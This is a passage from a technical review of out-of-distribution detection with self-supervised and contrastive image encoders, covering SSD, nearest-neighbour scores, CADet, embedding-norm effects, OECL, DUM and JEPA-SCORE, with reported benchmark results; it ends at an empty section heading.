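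Sehwag and colleagues also report that SSD beat a supervised network on 56% of the dataset pairs they tried. They scored both with Mahalanobis distance, which works poorly for the supervised network in some cases. The distance reached 55.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, while a classifier's highest probability reached 78.0%.

SSD's main advantage is that it can train on unlabelled images, which are easy to collect. On STL-10, adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the 5,000 training images raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 94.7% to 99.4%. Given five images from each unfamiliar class, the detector can also subtract an image's distance to those examples from its distance to the familiar data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, this raised the AUROC from 69.6% to 78.3%, though it requires knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar data to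 expect.

In one-class detection on CIFAR-10, SSD scored 90.0%, below CSI's 94.3%. To reach 90.0%, Sehwag and colleagues had to add a penalty that pulled embeddings towards the batch average, which fits the objection that contrastive training spreads a single class too widely.

### Nearest neighbours, with no assumption about shape

A mean and a covariance matrix describe a cloud of points well if it is roughly Gaussian, the shape of a bell curve in many dimensions. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the embeddings of each class in a trained classifier and found that they were not. Their alternative assumes no particular shape. It scales the embedding before the projection head to length one, finds the k-th closest training embedding, and measures the distance r_k to it. The detector accepts the input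 as familiar if

−r_k(z) ≥ λ

where λ is a threshold chosen so that 95% of familiar images pass. A short distance means that familiar data are dense around z. With n training embeddings in m dimensions, the estimated density is k / (c · n · r_k^(m−1)) for a constant c, so thresholding the distance amounts to thresholding the density.

Sun and colleagues compared this nearest-neighbour score with SSD+ on the same networks, trained with the supervised contrastive loss. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR@95 over five unfamiliar datasets was 11.1% for nearest neighbours and 16.5% for SSD+. The gap was larger on ImageNet, at 38.5% against 63.2%, which they attribute to ImageNet's many classes and complex data, which a Gaussian fits poorly. Part of the gap may arise because their SSD+ fits a Gaussian to each class, whereas Sehwag and colleagues got their best results from one cluster. Both networks learned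 from labels, so the comparison doesn't show which score is better on unlabelled features.

Scaling the embeddings to length one lowered FPR@95 by 61 points. Familiar images tend to have longer embeddings, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

On ImageNet, the detector took 10.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 28.3 for SSD+ and 7.0 for a plain classifier. Searching only a random 1% of the training embeddings cut the time to 7.0 milliseconds and raised FPR@95 by less than one percentage point. Training CSI on ImageNet would have taken three months on eight GPUs, so the comparison did not include it.

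### CADet, which compares copies of the test image

*CADet* (Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) aims to use one detector for both new classes and adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to make a classifier fail. An adversarial photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, so its embedding may be close to those of familiar images. But contrastive training teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image, and the network may do this less well when the image is adversarial.

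CADet makes 50 random copies of the test image, mostly by cropping and flipping, and embeds each one with a SimCLR-style encoder trained on ImageNet. It then computes two averages of cosine similarity. The first, m_in, compares the copies with one another. The second, m_out, compares them with copies of 300 familiar images. The score is

score = m_in + γ · m_out

Low scores indicate unfamiliar inputs. CADet sets the weight γ to make the two terms vary equally over another 2,000 familiar images, so tuning requires no unfamiliar ones. It then ranks the test image's score among the scores of those 2,000 images. Flagging images that score in the lowest 5% raises false alarms on about 5% of familiar images.

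The two averages change differently for new classes and adversarial attacks. Familiar images had an average m_in of 0.972 and m_out of 0.321. On ImageNet-O, a set of new classes chosen to be hard to detect, m_in barely changed (0.969) while m_out fell to 0.275. Under PGD, an attack that alters an image in many small steps, m_in fell to 0.954 and m_out only to 0.306.

CADet's AUROC averaged 96.1% over three kinds of attack, compared with 73.5% for the best competing method not tuned on adversarial images and 92.9% for the best one that was. The attacks targeted an ordinary classifier, so these results do not cover an attacker who also tries to fool CADet.

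CADet did less well on new classes. It scored 82.3% on ImageNet-O, slightly above the best supervised rival, but only 83.4% on photographs of plants from iNaturalist, where using a classifier's highest probability as the score gave 88.6%. Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect that the plants' backgrounds resemble those in ImageNet, which would hurt CADet because contrastive training makes heavy use of backgrounds. They also consider the results with a ResNet-50 too weak for real use.

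The table compares the cost of the three scores, assuming a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and ImageNet as the familiar data.

| Score | Passes through the network per test image | What the detector stores |
|---|---|---|
| SSD with one cluster | 1 | One average embedding and one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix |
| Nearest neighbours | 1, plus a search | About 1.2 million embeddings, or 12,000 with a 1% sample |
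| CADet | 50 | Embeddings of 15,000 copies of familiar images |

CADet's calibration took under ten minutes on one GPU, and its detection scores may hold up with fewer copies.

The same paper also tests whether a whole group of images is unfamiliar, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For images X and X′ from one source, images Y and Y′ from another, and a similarity function k,

MMD² = E[k(X, X′) + k(Y, Y′) − 2k(X, Y)]

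The test statistic is zero if the two sources are the same, and grows as images become more similar within each source than across the two. The test separated ImageNet-O from ImageNet with an AUROC of 64.3% when given three images at a time, and 97.6% when given 20. A shift that is hard to detect in one image can therefore be easy to detect in a small batch, if all the images come from the same source.

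### When unlabelled features match supervised ones

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, trained the same ResNet-50 in three ways: with MoCo, with the supervised contrastive loss, and as an ordinary classifier. They then scored all three with the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which requires labels even when the training did not. These are some of the AUROCs:

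| Familiar / unfamiliar | MoCo | Supervised contrastive | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.8% | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 90.8% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 78.4% | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 82.8% | 81.8% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 61.4% | 74.6% | 73.1% |

To measure how close two datasets are, they used the confusion log probability from Winkens and colleagues. Several classifiers trained on the classes of both datasets estimate how likely an unfamiliar image is to belong to each familiar class, and the measure is the logarithm of the average probability. For CIFAR-100 images, it ranged from −4.80 to −3.53 across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, or average probabilities of 0.8% to 2.9%. For SVHN images, the probabilities were below 0.2%.

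MoCo was competitive when the datasets differed strongly and clearly worse when they were similar. An exception was CIFAR-100 against MNIST, where MoCo scored only 39.8% and the classifier scored 65.6%.

MoCo did much worse when scored with a label-free density estimate like the one Sohn and colleagues used. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell to 57.4%, compared with 95.0% for the classifier.

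Keshtmand and colleagues attribute this to the number of directions in which the embeddings vary a lot. MoCo's embeddings had the most such directions on every dataset, probably because telling each image from all others requires capturing many kinds of difference. Familiar and unfamiliar images can share much of this variation, which makes them close in ordinary distance. Class labels show which directions separate the classes, so a class-based Mahalanobis distance can use the extra detail.

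SSD's high scores show that contrastive features do not need labels to be useful for detection. Its setup differed from that of Keshtmand and colleagues in two ways that probably matter. They scored the 128 numbers that the loss is applied to, while SSD scores the embedding before the projection head. They also used a temperature of 0.07, against SSD's 0.5, and Sehwag and colleagues found that reducing the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered the detection score by 4 points on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

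### New classes that look like the old ones

Even CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ from each other more than the classes within many practical datasets do. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, held out a quarter of the classes within one dataset and treated them as out-of-distribution. They trained SimCLR on the rest and applied both SSD's score and a nearest-neighbour score. Their supervised baseline was a classifier's highest predicted probability.

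| Dataset | SimCLR, SSD score | SimCLR, nearest neighbours | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 55.0% | 52.0% | 70.8% |
| Car models | 52.7% | 52.5% | 69.2% |
| Food | 64.4% | 61.1% | 78.8% |

On faces and cars, the unlabelled detectors were close to chance. The paper calls this problem label blindness and proves that it occurs when an image has two independent parts, one that solves the self-supervised task and another that determines the label. A network that keeps only the information required for its task then keeps nothing about the label, so no score computed from its features can detect a new label. For example, SimCLR can match two views of a face by the person's appearance without learning anything about the expression.

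The theorem describes an extreme case, because real encoders keep some information their task doesn't need. SimCLR, for example, retains information about rotation in its features before the projection head. On held-out classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which look less alike, SimCLR did reasonably well. The supervised classifier also had trouble, accepting 81% to 89% of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold.

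### Which image frequencies reveal unfamiliar inputs

An image, like a sound, can be split into frequencies. Low frequencies contain broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies contain edges, fine texture and noise. In *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection*, Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested which frequencies make unfamiliar inputs stand out. They filtered images to keep only one frequency band, passed them through trained encoders, and measured the MMD² between the features of CIFAR-100 and those of other datasets.

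Middle and high frequencies separated the datasets more clearly than low frequencies did. This held for an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, SimCLR, supervised contrastive training, and PALM, a method designed for OOD detection. Low frequencies capture the broad layout of light and colour, much of which familiar and unfamiliar photographs probably share.

An image reduced to one frequency band looks odd whatever its source, so the experiment shows how encoders respond to isolated bands but does not prove which bands they use on normal images. Some of the high-frequency difference may also come from how each dataset was resized or compressed, as it did in the faulty test sets that Tack and colleagues identified.

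Cheng and colleagues tested whether high frequencies help detection by adding a fourth input channel, containing the image's fine detail, to the usual red, green and blue. They trained the network on CIFAR-100 with PALM's labelled objective and scored it with Mahalanobis distance. Average FPR@95 fell from 33.4% to 25.7%. Over three random seeds, it fell from 31.3% to 26.4%, with almost no change in AUROC.

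A control that put low frequencies in the extra channel did nearly as well, at 28.0%, while one with an empty channel scored 54.0%, much worse than having no extra channel. The improvement is therefore hard to attribute to high frequencies alone. The fine-detail channel improved detection of photographs of places when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, but worsened it when the familiar data was 100 ImageNet classes. In that case, FPR@95 was 52.0% with the channel and 41.2% for PALM without it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recognising a scene as a whole matters more than fine detail on the ImageNet data.

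### Tables of numbers, where self-supervision did not help

Tabular data, such as medical records or network connection logs, consist of rows with a fixed set of columns. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023), in *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, compared self-supervised features with the raw columns on 26 such datasets. They trained networks on normal rows only, with tasks that included predicting how a row had been shuffled or rotated, filling in altered values, and contrastive learning with InfoNCE or VICReg. They ran several standard detectors on the features. No task produced features that beat nearest neighbours on the raw columns.

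The HTTP dataset shows what went wrong. It has over 500,000 network connections described by three columns, and 0.4% of the connections are attacks. On the raw columns, the detectors had a median AUROC of 99.7%. On features from the rotation task, nearest neighbours fell to 71.8%, although several other detectors stayed around 99%. A simple classifier trained with labels also separated attacks from normal connections at 99%, so the features had kept the relevant information.

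Mai and colleagues conclude that the networks add irrelevant directions, which obscure the useful distances. Suppose a single column separates anomalies from normal rows, with an anomaly typically 3.3 units from a normal row and two normal rows 1.4 apart. Adding 100 columns of random noise with variance 1 changes these distances to about 14.5 and 14.2. The useful column is still there, but nearest-neighbour distances now barely separate anomalies from normal rows.

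In two further experiments that support this explanation, the directions of greatest variance were, as with images, a poor guide to which inputs were unfamiliar. Mai and colleagues trained networks that turned two-column toy data into 128 features. Detection got worse in almost every case, and improved again when they removed the half of the directions with the most variance. Removing the top 10% of directions also helped on the real datasets.

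Self-supervised training helps more with images than with tables because raw pixels are a bad basis for measuring distance, and because cropping or recolouring a photograph usually leaves its subject intact. Table columns often have a clear meaning already, and nobody knows in general which changes to a row are harmless. On artificial anomalies, however, contrastive features beat the raw columns when the anomalies deviated from their local cluster or formed clusters of their own, and rotation and mask prediction did so when the anomalies broke the usual relationships between columns.

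## Embedding length as a sign of familiarity

The losses of SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam depend only on the directions of embeddings, not their lengths. Yet in the CSI experiments, length alone was a better familiarity score than similarity to the nearest training image.

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) explain this in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* by studying the training updates instead of the loss. They measure length where the loss applies, after the projection head in SimCLR and after the predictor in SimSiam.

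### Why a training step lengthens an embedding

Take an embedding z of length ρ, and let φ be the angle between z and its positive partner. Moving z along its own direction changes its length but not φ, so the similarity stays the same. Only sideways movement matters, and a given sideways movement turns a long vector less than a short one. The gradient of the similarity is therefore

(1/ρ) · [t − (t · ẑ) ẑ]

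where ẑ is z scaled to length one and t is the partner scaled to length one. The part in brackets is the component of t perpendicular to z, and its length is sin φ. A training step with step size γ adds γ times this gradient to z. The addition is at right angles to z, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length:

‖z′‖² = ρ² + γ² sin²φ / ρ²

The last term is never negative, so a step can't shorten the embedding.

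Suppose the step size is 1 and the partner is 60 degrees away. An embedding of length 2 moves sideways by sin 60° / 2, or 0.433, which turns it about 12.2 degrees and lengthens it to 2.05. An embedding of length 4 moves sideways by only 0.217. Because it is also twice as long, it turns about 3.1 degrees and grows to 4.01. Doubling the length cuts the turn to about a quarter.

Draganov and colleagues' bound on progress has the same form. If both embeddings in a pair have length ρ and both take a step, their cosine similarity rises by less than

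2γ sin²φ / ρ²

In the example, the bound is 0.375 at length 2 and 0.094 at length 4, and the actual gains are 0.31 and 0.09. The bound can fail slightly for pairs more than 90 degrees apart, because the end of the proof assumes a positive cosine. Such pairs are common only at the start of training. After one epoch on CIFAR-100, they made up 11% of SimCLR's positive pairs and 21% of SimSiam's. After 16 epochs, they made up at most 1% for either method.

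The argument also applies to InfoNCE, because each negative adds a term to the gradient that is perpendicular to the embedding and divided by the embedding's length. Face recognition researchers had already noticed in 2017 that such losses make embeddings longer.

Training is fast only when embeddings are short, but it also lengthens them. Draganov and colleagues call this the embedding-norm effect. In a simulation, they applied the gradient directly to 500 pairs of points until the average similarity passed 0.999. Long embeddings slowed convergence far more than wide angles did, because length can grow without limit, while the angle has a large effect only near 180 degrees.

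### Why familiar inputs end up longer

If the angle stayed at 60 degrees, an embedding of length 2 would grow to about 3.6 after 100 steps and 6.2 after 1,000. The angle shrinks as training succeeds, so actual growth is slower, but an embedding that receives more updates should still end up longer.

An encoder computes every image's embedding with the same weights, so an update for one photograph of a dog also changes the embeddings of similar photographs. The more training images an image resembles, the more of these updates it benefits from.

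Draganov and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They drew 4,000 points around four random centres on a sphere, turned each point into 64 numbers with a random matrix, and trained a small network on these with a supervised form of InfoNCE. They measured crowding by the distance from each embedding to its tenth-nearest neighbour. Embeddings in crowded regions tended to be longer, and none in the most crowded regions were short. In a second run, one class supplied about half the data, the next about a quarter, and so on. More common classes ended up with longer embeddings on average.

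### Lengths of familiar and unfamiliar images

To test real images, Draganov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR and with SimSiam for 512 epochs, on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They measured the average embedding length for training images, new images from the same dataset, and images from the other dataset. In the table, the training images' average is 1.

| Method and training data | Training images | New images, same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
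|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| SimSiam, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SimSiam, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

Embeddings were shortest for the other dataset in all four cases, even though CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are hard to tell apart. A detector has to separate new images of a familiar kind from unfamiliar ones, so the difference that matters is between the last two columns. That gap is wide for SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10 and much narrower when it is trained on CIFAR-100, plausibly because CIFAR-100's 100 classes are varied enough to make CIFAR-10's images look fairly familiar.

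SimSiam's embeddings were also much shorter for new images of the same kind as the training images than for the training images. Their length therefore partly reflects whether the network trained on a given image, which doesn't help detect new classes.

### Length as a measure of confidence

Length also varies among familiar images. Draganov and colleagues grouped the embeddings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 (a set of 100 ImageNet classes) by length and measured how often a nearest-neighbour vote gave the right class in each group. Accuracy rose steadily with length for both SimCLR and SimSiam, even though the vote used cosine similarity, which ignores length.

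People also tended to agree more about images with longer embeddings. In one set of CIFAR labels, several annotators had labelled each training image, and their consensus was more often correct when the embedding was longer. Another set has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and the entropy of those labels fell as embedding length grew. Entropy measures disagreement here, and is 0 if everyone chooses "cat" and 0.69 if half choose "cat" and half choose "dog".

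In each CIFAR-10 class, the ten images with the longest embeddings are typical examples, and the ten with the shortest are hard to identify. Draganov and colleagues compare the feature space to a spiky ball, with the spikes in the regions of known data.

These results make embedding length a less reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A short embedding may come from a new kind of object or from a badly cropped image of a familiar one, such as a frog, and the length doesn't distinguish the two.

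### Where the explanation falls short

The derivation treats each embedding as free to move independently, but real embeddings all come from the same weights, so an update that lengthens one may shorten another. SimSiam's embeddings sometimes shrank during training even without weight decay, which Draganov and colleagues attribute to the shared weights.

Weight decay has a stronger effect on embedding length. Without it, SimCLR's embeddings kept getting longer. With a suitable amount, they gradually shortened and accuracy improved, but with far too much, the network collapsed. *Understanding Normalization in Contrastive Representation Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Le-Gia and Ahn, 2023) reports a similar pattern. Lengths rose rapidly for a few epochs and then fell for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the familiar images' embeddings became clearly longer than the unfamiliar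 ones' as training went on. So length can still indicate familiarity when embeddings shrink during training, as long as the familiar ones stay longer.

Absolute embedding length means little across models. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with the Adam optimiser, SimCLR's embeddings had a length of 81 in the ordinary set-up, 2 when the initial weights were smaller, and 175 when the gradients were rescaled. A length threshold chosen for one network therefore can't be reused for another. The derivation also doesn't apply to DINO, whose loss compares probabilities instead of cosine similarities.

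No theorem yet links an embedding's length to its input's distance from the training data. Draganov and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether length bounds classification accuracy. For unfamiliar images, they report differences in average length, which don't determine the AUROC because it also depends on how much the lengths of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

Embedding length may therefore be a weak detector by itself. It can also make distance-based detectors less accurate, so some of them normalize embeddings to unit length before computing a Mahalanobis distance.

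### Smaller initial weights and rescaled gradients

Draganov and colleagues tried two methods meant to stop long embeddings from slowing training. Cut-initialisation divides all the network's starting weights by a constant (3 for SimCLR and 9 for SimSiam) and relies on weight decay to keep the embeddings short. GradScale multiplies each embedding's gradient by the embedding's length, which cancels the division by ρ in the formula.

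On ordinary datasets, the gains were mostly modest. Cut-initialisation raised SimCLR's nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.6% to 60.1%, and SimSiam's on ImageNet-100 from 62.0% to 67.2%. GradScale helped SimCLR on the smaller datasets but failed on ImageNet-100, where accuracy was 1%, no better than guessing. Training with GradScale also failed to converge for methods that use no negatives.

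The gains were larger when some classes were much rarer than others. The unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images of the most common class and about 130 of the rarest, and the flower dataset is naturally unbalanced. The table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy after 500 epochs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unbalanced | CIFAR-100, unbalanced | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 56.5% | 24.3% | 42.6% |
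| SimCLR, smaller initial weights | 61.1% | 26.3% | 61.6% |
| SimCLR, rescaled gradients | 61.3% | 29.1% | 47.2% |
| SimSiam | 47.0% | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| SimSiam, smaller initial weights | 61.7% | 31.5% | 39.9% |

Their explanation is that common classes get longer embeddings than rare ones, so the network learns at different speeds from different images, which destabilises training. They don't know why methods without negatives are more sensitive to this.

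### Pushing outliers towards length zero

Le-Gia and Ahn give a different reason why training images get long embeddings, based on how the views of an image scatter. When the average of an image's views is longer, the views agree better in direction, even if they scatter just as much. For example, if views typically land 1 unit to the side of their average, a typical view points about 27 degrees away from an average of length 2, but only about 6 degrees away from an average of length 10.

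Their theorem assumes that the embeddings of an image's views follow a Gaussian distribution. Let μ be the length of the average embedding and σ the spread along its direction. The expected cosine similarity of two views rises with μ and is at most

[Φ(μ/σ) − Φ(−μ/σ)]²

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a. This limit is 0.47 when μ equals σ, 0.91 when μ is twice σ, and 0.99 when it is three times σ. Good alignment therefore requires an average that is long compared with the spread. The theorem doesn't prove that unfamiliar images get shorter embeddings, but Le-Gia and Ahn's measurements suggest that they do. The sideways spread was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar images, while the ratio of average length to spread became much larger for the familiar ones.

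The two accounts are compatible because Draganov and colleagues describe what a single update does to an embedding, while Le-Gia and Ahn describe which arrangement of views gives a low loss.

Le-Gia and Ahn also use length during training. Their method, OECL, adds a term to SimCLR's loss that pulls the embeddings of outliers towards zero:

L = L_contrastive + α · E‖f(t(x))‖

Here x is an outlier image, t a random alteration, f(t(x)) the embedding before scaling to length one, and α a weight. The outliers can be a large collection of unrelated pictures or altered copies of the training images. With altered copies, the method starts from CSI, treats upright images and those rotated by 90° as normal, and pulls the embeddings of copies rotated by 180° and 270° towards zero.

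To score a new image, OECL averages the embeddings of 32 random views and takes the squared length of the average. Embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel out, which lowers the score. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have length 3, but their average has length about 2.1.

The table gives AUROCs for one-class detection. DIOR consists of aerial photographs and Raabin-WBC of microscope images of white blood cells.

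| Familiar data | SimCLR | CSI | OECL, rotated copies | OECL, outside images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet-30 | 64.8% | 91.6% | 87.3% | 97.7% |
| DIOR | 72.8% | 78.5% | 40.4% | 91.1% |
| Raabin-WBC | 85.9% | 62.3% | 62.1% | 88.6% |

Training with outside images improved detection on every dataset, though only by about 3 points on the blood cells. It also gives this version an advantage over SimCLR and CSI, which train on familiar images only. Using rotated copies as the outside images worked on CIFAR-10 but gave below-chance results on DIOR, a dataset of aerial photographs. An aerial photograph looks normal upside down, so the extra term was shortening the embeddings of normal-looking images.

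The outside images helped much less when the familiar data contained several classes. With one class held out as unfamiliar, OECL beat SimCLR on CIFAR-10 (94.6% against 83.9%) but scored slightly lower on DIOR (87.3% against 87.7%) and on the blood cells (82.2% against 83.6%). The choice of outliers mattered in another test on blood cells, where ImageNet photographs became less useful as the training set grew, while images of other cell types continued to help.

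Pretrained networks are a strong alternative on everyday photographs. After fine-tuning with outliers, CLIP, a model pretrained on image-caption pairs, scored 99.6% on one-class CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on DIOR, but only 51.0% on the blood cells.

### Learning a separate uncertainty

Length is a by-product of training and may not be the best available measure of confidence. In *A Simple Framework for Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning*, Wu and Goodman (2020) keep a trained SimCLR encoder fixed and train a second network, the Deep Uncertainty Model (DUM), to measure confidence. DUM turns each embedding into a Gaussian distribution centred on it, predicting only the variance in each dimension. A high overall variance marks an input as unfamiliar.

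To reward sensible variances during training, DUM takes two groups of images, alters each image at random, and computes a weighted average embedding for each group. An embedding's weight in each dimension is one divided by its variance there. For example, if two embeddings have the values 1 and 0 in some dimension, with variances of 0.25 and 1, their weights are 4 and 1 and the average is 0.8. Training maximizes the dot product of the two group averages.

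The groups contain different images, so the model can raise the dot product by giving low variance to embeddings that resemble what the groups have in common and high variance to unusual ones. Fixing the centres prevents the model from moving all the embeddings to one point. Each group must contain more than one image, because the weight of a single embedding cancels out.

On ImageNet, the images with the lowest variance were centred and uncluttered, much like those with long embeddings, while the images with the highest variance were crowded or partly hidden, much like those with short embeddings. Among views of the same image, small crops had the highest variance.

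Wu and Goodman compared DUM with detectors that use labels. One of these, the supervised Mahalanobis detector, fits Gaussians to the inner layers of a classifier trained with labels. The table also includes a version of DUM with one variance for all dimensions.

| Familiar / unfamiliar | Classifier's highest probability | Supervised Mahalanobis | DUM | DUM, one variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 89.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 83.5% |
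| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 79.3% | 98.4% | 94.5% | 53.6% |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 99.3% | 86.4% | 72.4% |

DUM came close to the best supervised detectors when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. When SVHN was the familiar data, DUM did worse than even the simplest supervised detector at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but better at detecting images from Tiny ImageNet (96.1% against 93.5%) and LSUN (97.4% against 91.5%). The large drop with a single variance per image suggests that one number captures much less than a separate value for each dimension. Embedding length is also one number per image, but it comes from a different process, so this is only indirect evidence against it.

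The comparison didn't include CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the usual near-OOD test. DUM also scored 99.3% on CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet and 99.8% against LSUN. Resizing noise of the kind Tack and colleagues found may have inflated these scores, because Wu and Goodman followed earlier papers in choosing their test sets.

DUM can also run on tables of numbers without a SimCLR encoder. It matched or beat ten other detectors on 11 of 14 such datasets, and scored 98.0% on a large set of network intrusions, where the next best scored 85.5%. The unlabelled training data in these tests included the anomalies, whereas Mai and colleagues trained only on normal rows.

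Wu and Goodman also tested whether variance could distinguish clean images of known classes from versions altered by noise, blur, weather effects or compression, a form of covariate shift. AUROCs ranged from 52.4% for frost on CIFAR-10 to 88.3% for Gaussian noise on Tiny ImageNet. These scores are too low to identify individual damaged images reliably, but over a large batch the difference in average variance was statistically significant for nearly every kind of damage.

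## JEPA-SCORE, which reads data density from a trained encoder

The detectors described so far use the position or length of an embedding. In *Gaussian Embeddings*, Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) instead use the encoder's sensitivity, which is how much its output changes when the image changes slightly. They argue that this sensitivity shows how common an image is in the training data, and call the measure JEPA-SCORE. Computing it requires only the trained encoder and the image, without labels or stored training images.

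Yann LeCun introduced the name joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022 for networks that learn to predict the embedding of one view from that of another. Balestriero and colleagues use it more broadly for any method that pulls views together and prevents collapse, including SimCLR, MoCo, VICReg and DINO. I-JEPA, which predicts the embeddings of hidden blocks of an image from a visible block, is also a JEPA.

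### How stretching reveals density

All these methods spread embeddings out, using negatives, penalties or a slowly moving teacher. If the data are crowded in some regions and sparse in others, a network can spread them evenly only by stretching the crowded regions and squeezing the sparse ones. The amount of stretching at an input should therefore indicate how dense the data are around it.

This holds exactly in a one-dimensional example. Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so values near 1 are common and values near 0 are rare. The map f(x) = x² spreads the data evenly between 0 and 1. About 3.6% of the data lie between 0.89 and 0.91, and f stretches this interval from a width of 0.02 to 0.036. Only 0.4% lie between 0.09 and 0.11, and f squeezes that interval to 0.004. The slope of f at x is 2x, which equals the density, so we can compute the density from f without seeing any data.

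With many dimensions, the Jacobian matrix J takes the place of the slope. Each of its entries gives the rate at which one number in the embedding changes as one number in the input changes. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the factors by which the encoder stretches or squeezes a tiny neighbourhood of the input along perpendicular directions, and their product is the change in volume. If the encoder maps each input to a different embedding, the change-of-variables formula from probability theory gives

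p_embedding(f(x)) = p_data(x) / (σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σ_r)

where r is the number of non-zero singular values. If the embeddings are evenly spread, the left side is the same for every input, so p_data(x) must be proportional to the product. Taking logarithms gives the score:

JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ_k log σ_k(J(x))

For example, singular values of 3 and 0.5 have a product of 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 gives a score of 0.41. A higher score means a denser region. The computation raises any singular value below one millionth to one millionth, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

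The same argument applies to Gaussian embeddings. If a vector has K independent standard Gaussian coordinates and we divide it by √K, its squared length averages 1 with a variance of 2/K. With 2,048 coordinates, the standard deviation of the squared length is about 0.03, so nearly all such vectors lie close to the unit sphere, and their directions are spread evenly.

### Scores for synthetic data and real images

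Balestriero and colleagues first tested the score on mixtures of Gaussians, whose true density they could compute. They varied the number of input dimensions from 64 to 512 and the number of samples from 512 to 4,096. The correlation between the score and the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. More samples usually raised the correlation, but with 256 dimensions it was 0.82 for the smallest sample and 0.76 for the largest.

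They then applied the score to four pretrained encoders: DINOv2, two versions of I-JEPA (one trained on ImageNet and one on a larger collection of ImageNet images), and MetaCLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions. Within an ImageNet class, the encoders largely agreed on which images were the most and least likely. For classes of birds, high-scoring images tended to show birds in flight, and low-scoring ones tended to show sitting birds.

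The test on unfamiliar data scored 5,000 images from each of several datasets, including ImageNet, the handwritten digits of MNIST, and photographs of galaxies. Galaxies scored much lower than ImageNet images. The encoders with more pretraining data assigned lower likelihood to both galaxies and digits than the I-JEPA model trained only on ImageNet did.

This evidence consists of plotted score distributions. Balestriero and colleagues don't report AUROC or FPR@95, and they don't compare the score with other detectors. Digits and galaxies are far-OOD for an encoder trained on everyday photographs, so the plots don't show whether the score could separate similar datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

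### What the argument assumes

The theorem holds "at optimality", meaning for an encoder that has fully minimised its loss. Real encoders don't reach this point, so their embeddings are not perfectly spread. The log density of the data then has two parts, the JEPA-SCORE and the log density of the embedding, which the score omits.

Omitting the embedding term may have little effect on rankings. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) examined Glow, a network that generates images and computes their density with the same change-of-variables formula. Glow's density ranking of CIFAR-10 images had a correlation of 0.9975 with the ranking from the stretching term alone, but only 0.59 with the ranking from the embedding term. Glow is a different kind of network, so this evidence is indirect.

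The second assumption concerns inputs that share an embedding. A 224 × 224 colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers and a ResNet-50 embedding of 2,048, so many images must share one. Training also encourages views of the same image to share an embedding. The formula sums p_data/(σ₁ · … · σ_r) over all inputs with the same embedding, so spreading the embeddings evenly fixes only that sum, not the individual terms.

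Suppose two inputs share an embedding and have densities 3 and 1. If the encoder stretches them by factors of 3 and 1, density divided by stretch sums to 3/3 + 1/1 = 2, and the scores reflect the densities. Stretching both by 2 gives the same sum, 1.5 + 0.5, but equal scores. Stretching them by 1.6 and 8 also gives 2, and the rarer input gets the higher score. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that the network learns the density only up to rescaling within each group of inputs that share an embedding.

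Spreading the embeddings evenly constrains the stretching only where there are training data. For unfamiliar inputs far from those data, the encoder's sensitivity depends on how the network extrapolates, and the proof does not guarantee that this sensitivity is low.

Density also depends on how we describe the input. In the one-dimensional example, 0.9 is nine times as dense as 0.1 when we measure x, but the two are equally dense when we measure x². *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues from this that even a perfect density model cannot identify anomalies without further assumptions about what counts as one. Pixels are only one way to describe an image, and an equally valid description could change which images have low density.

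### Why unfamiliar images can have high density

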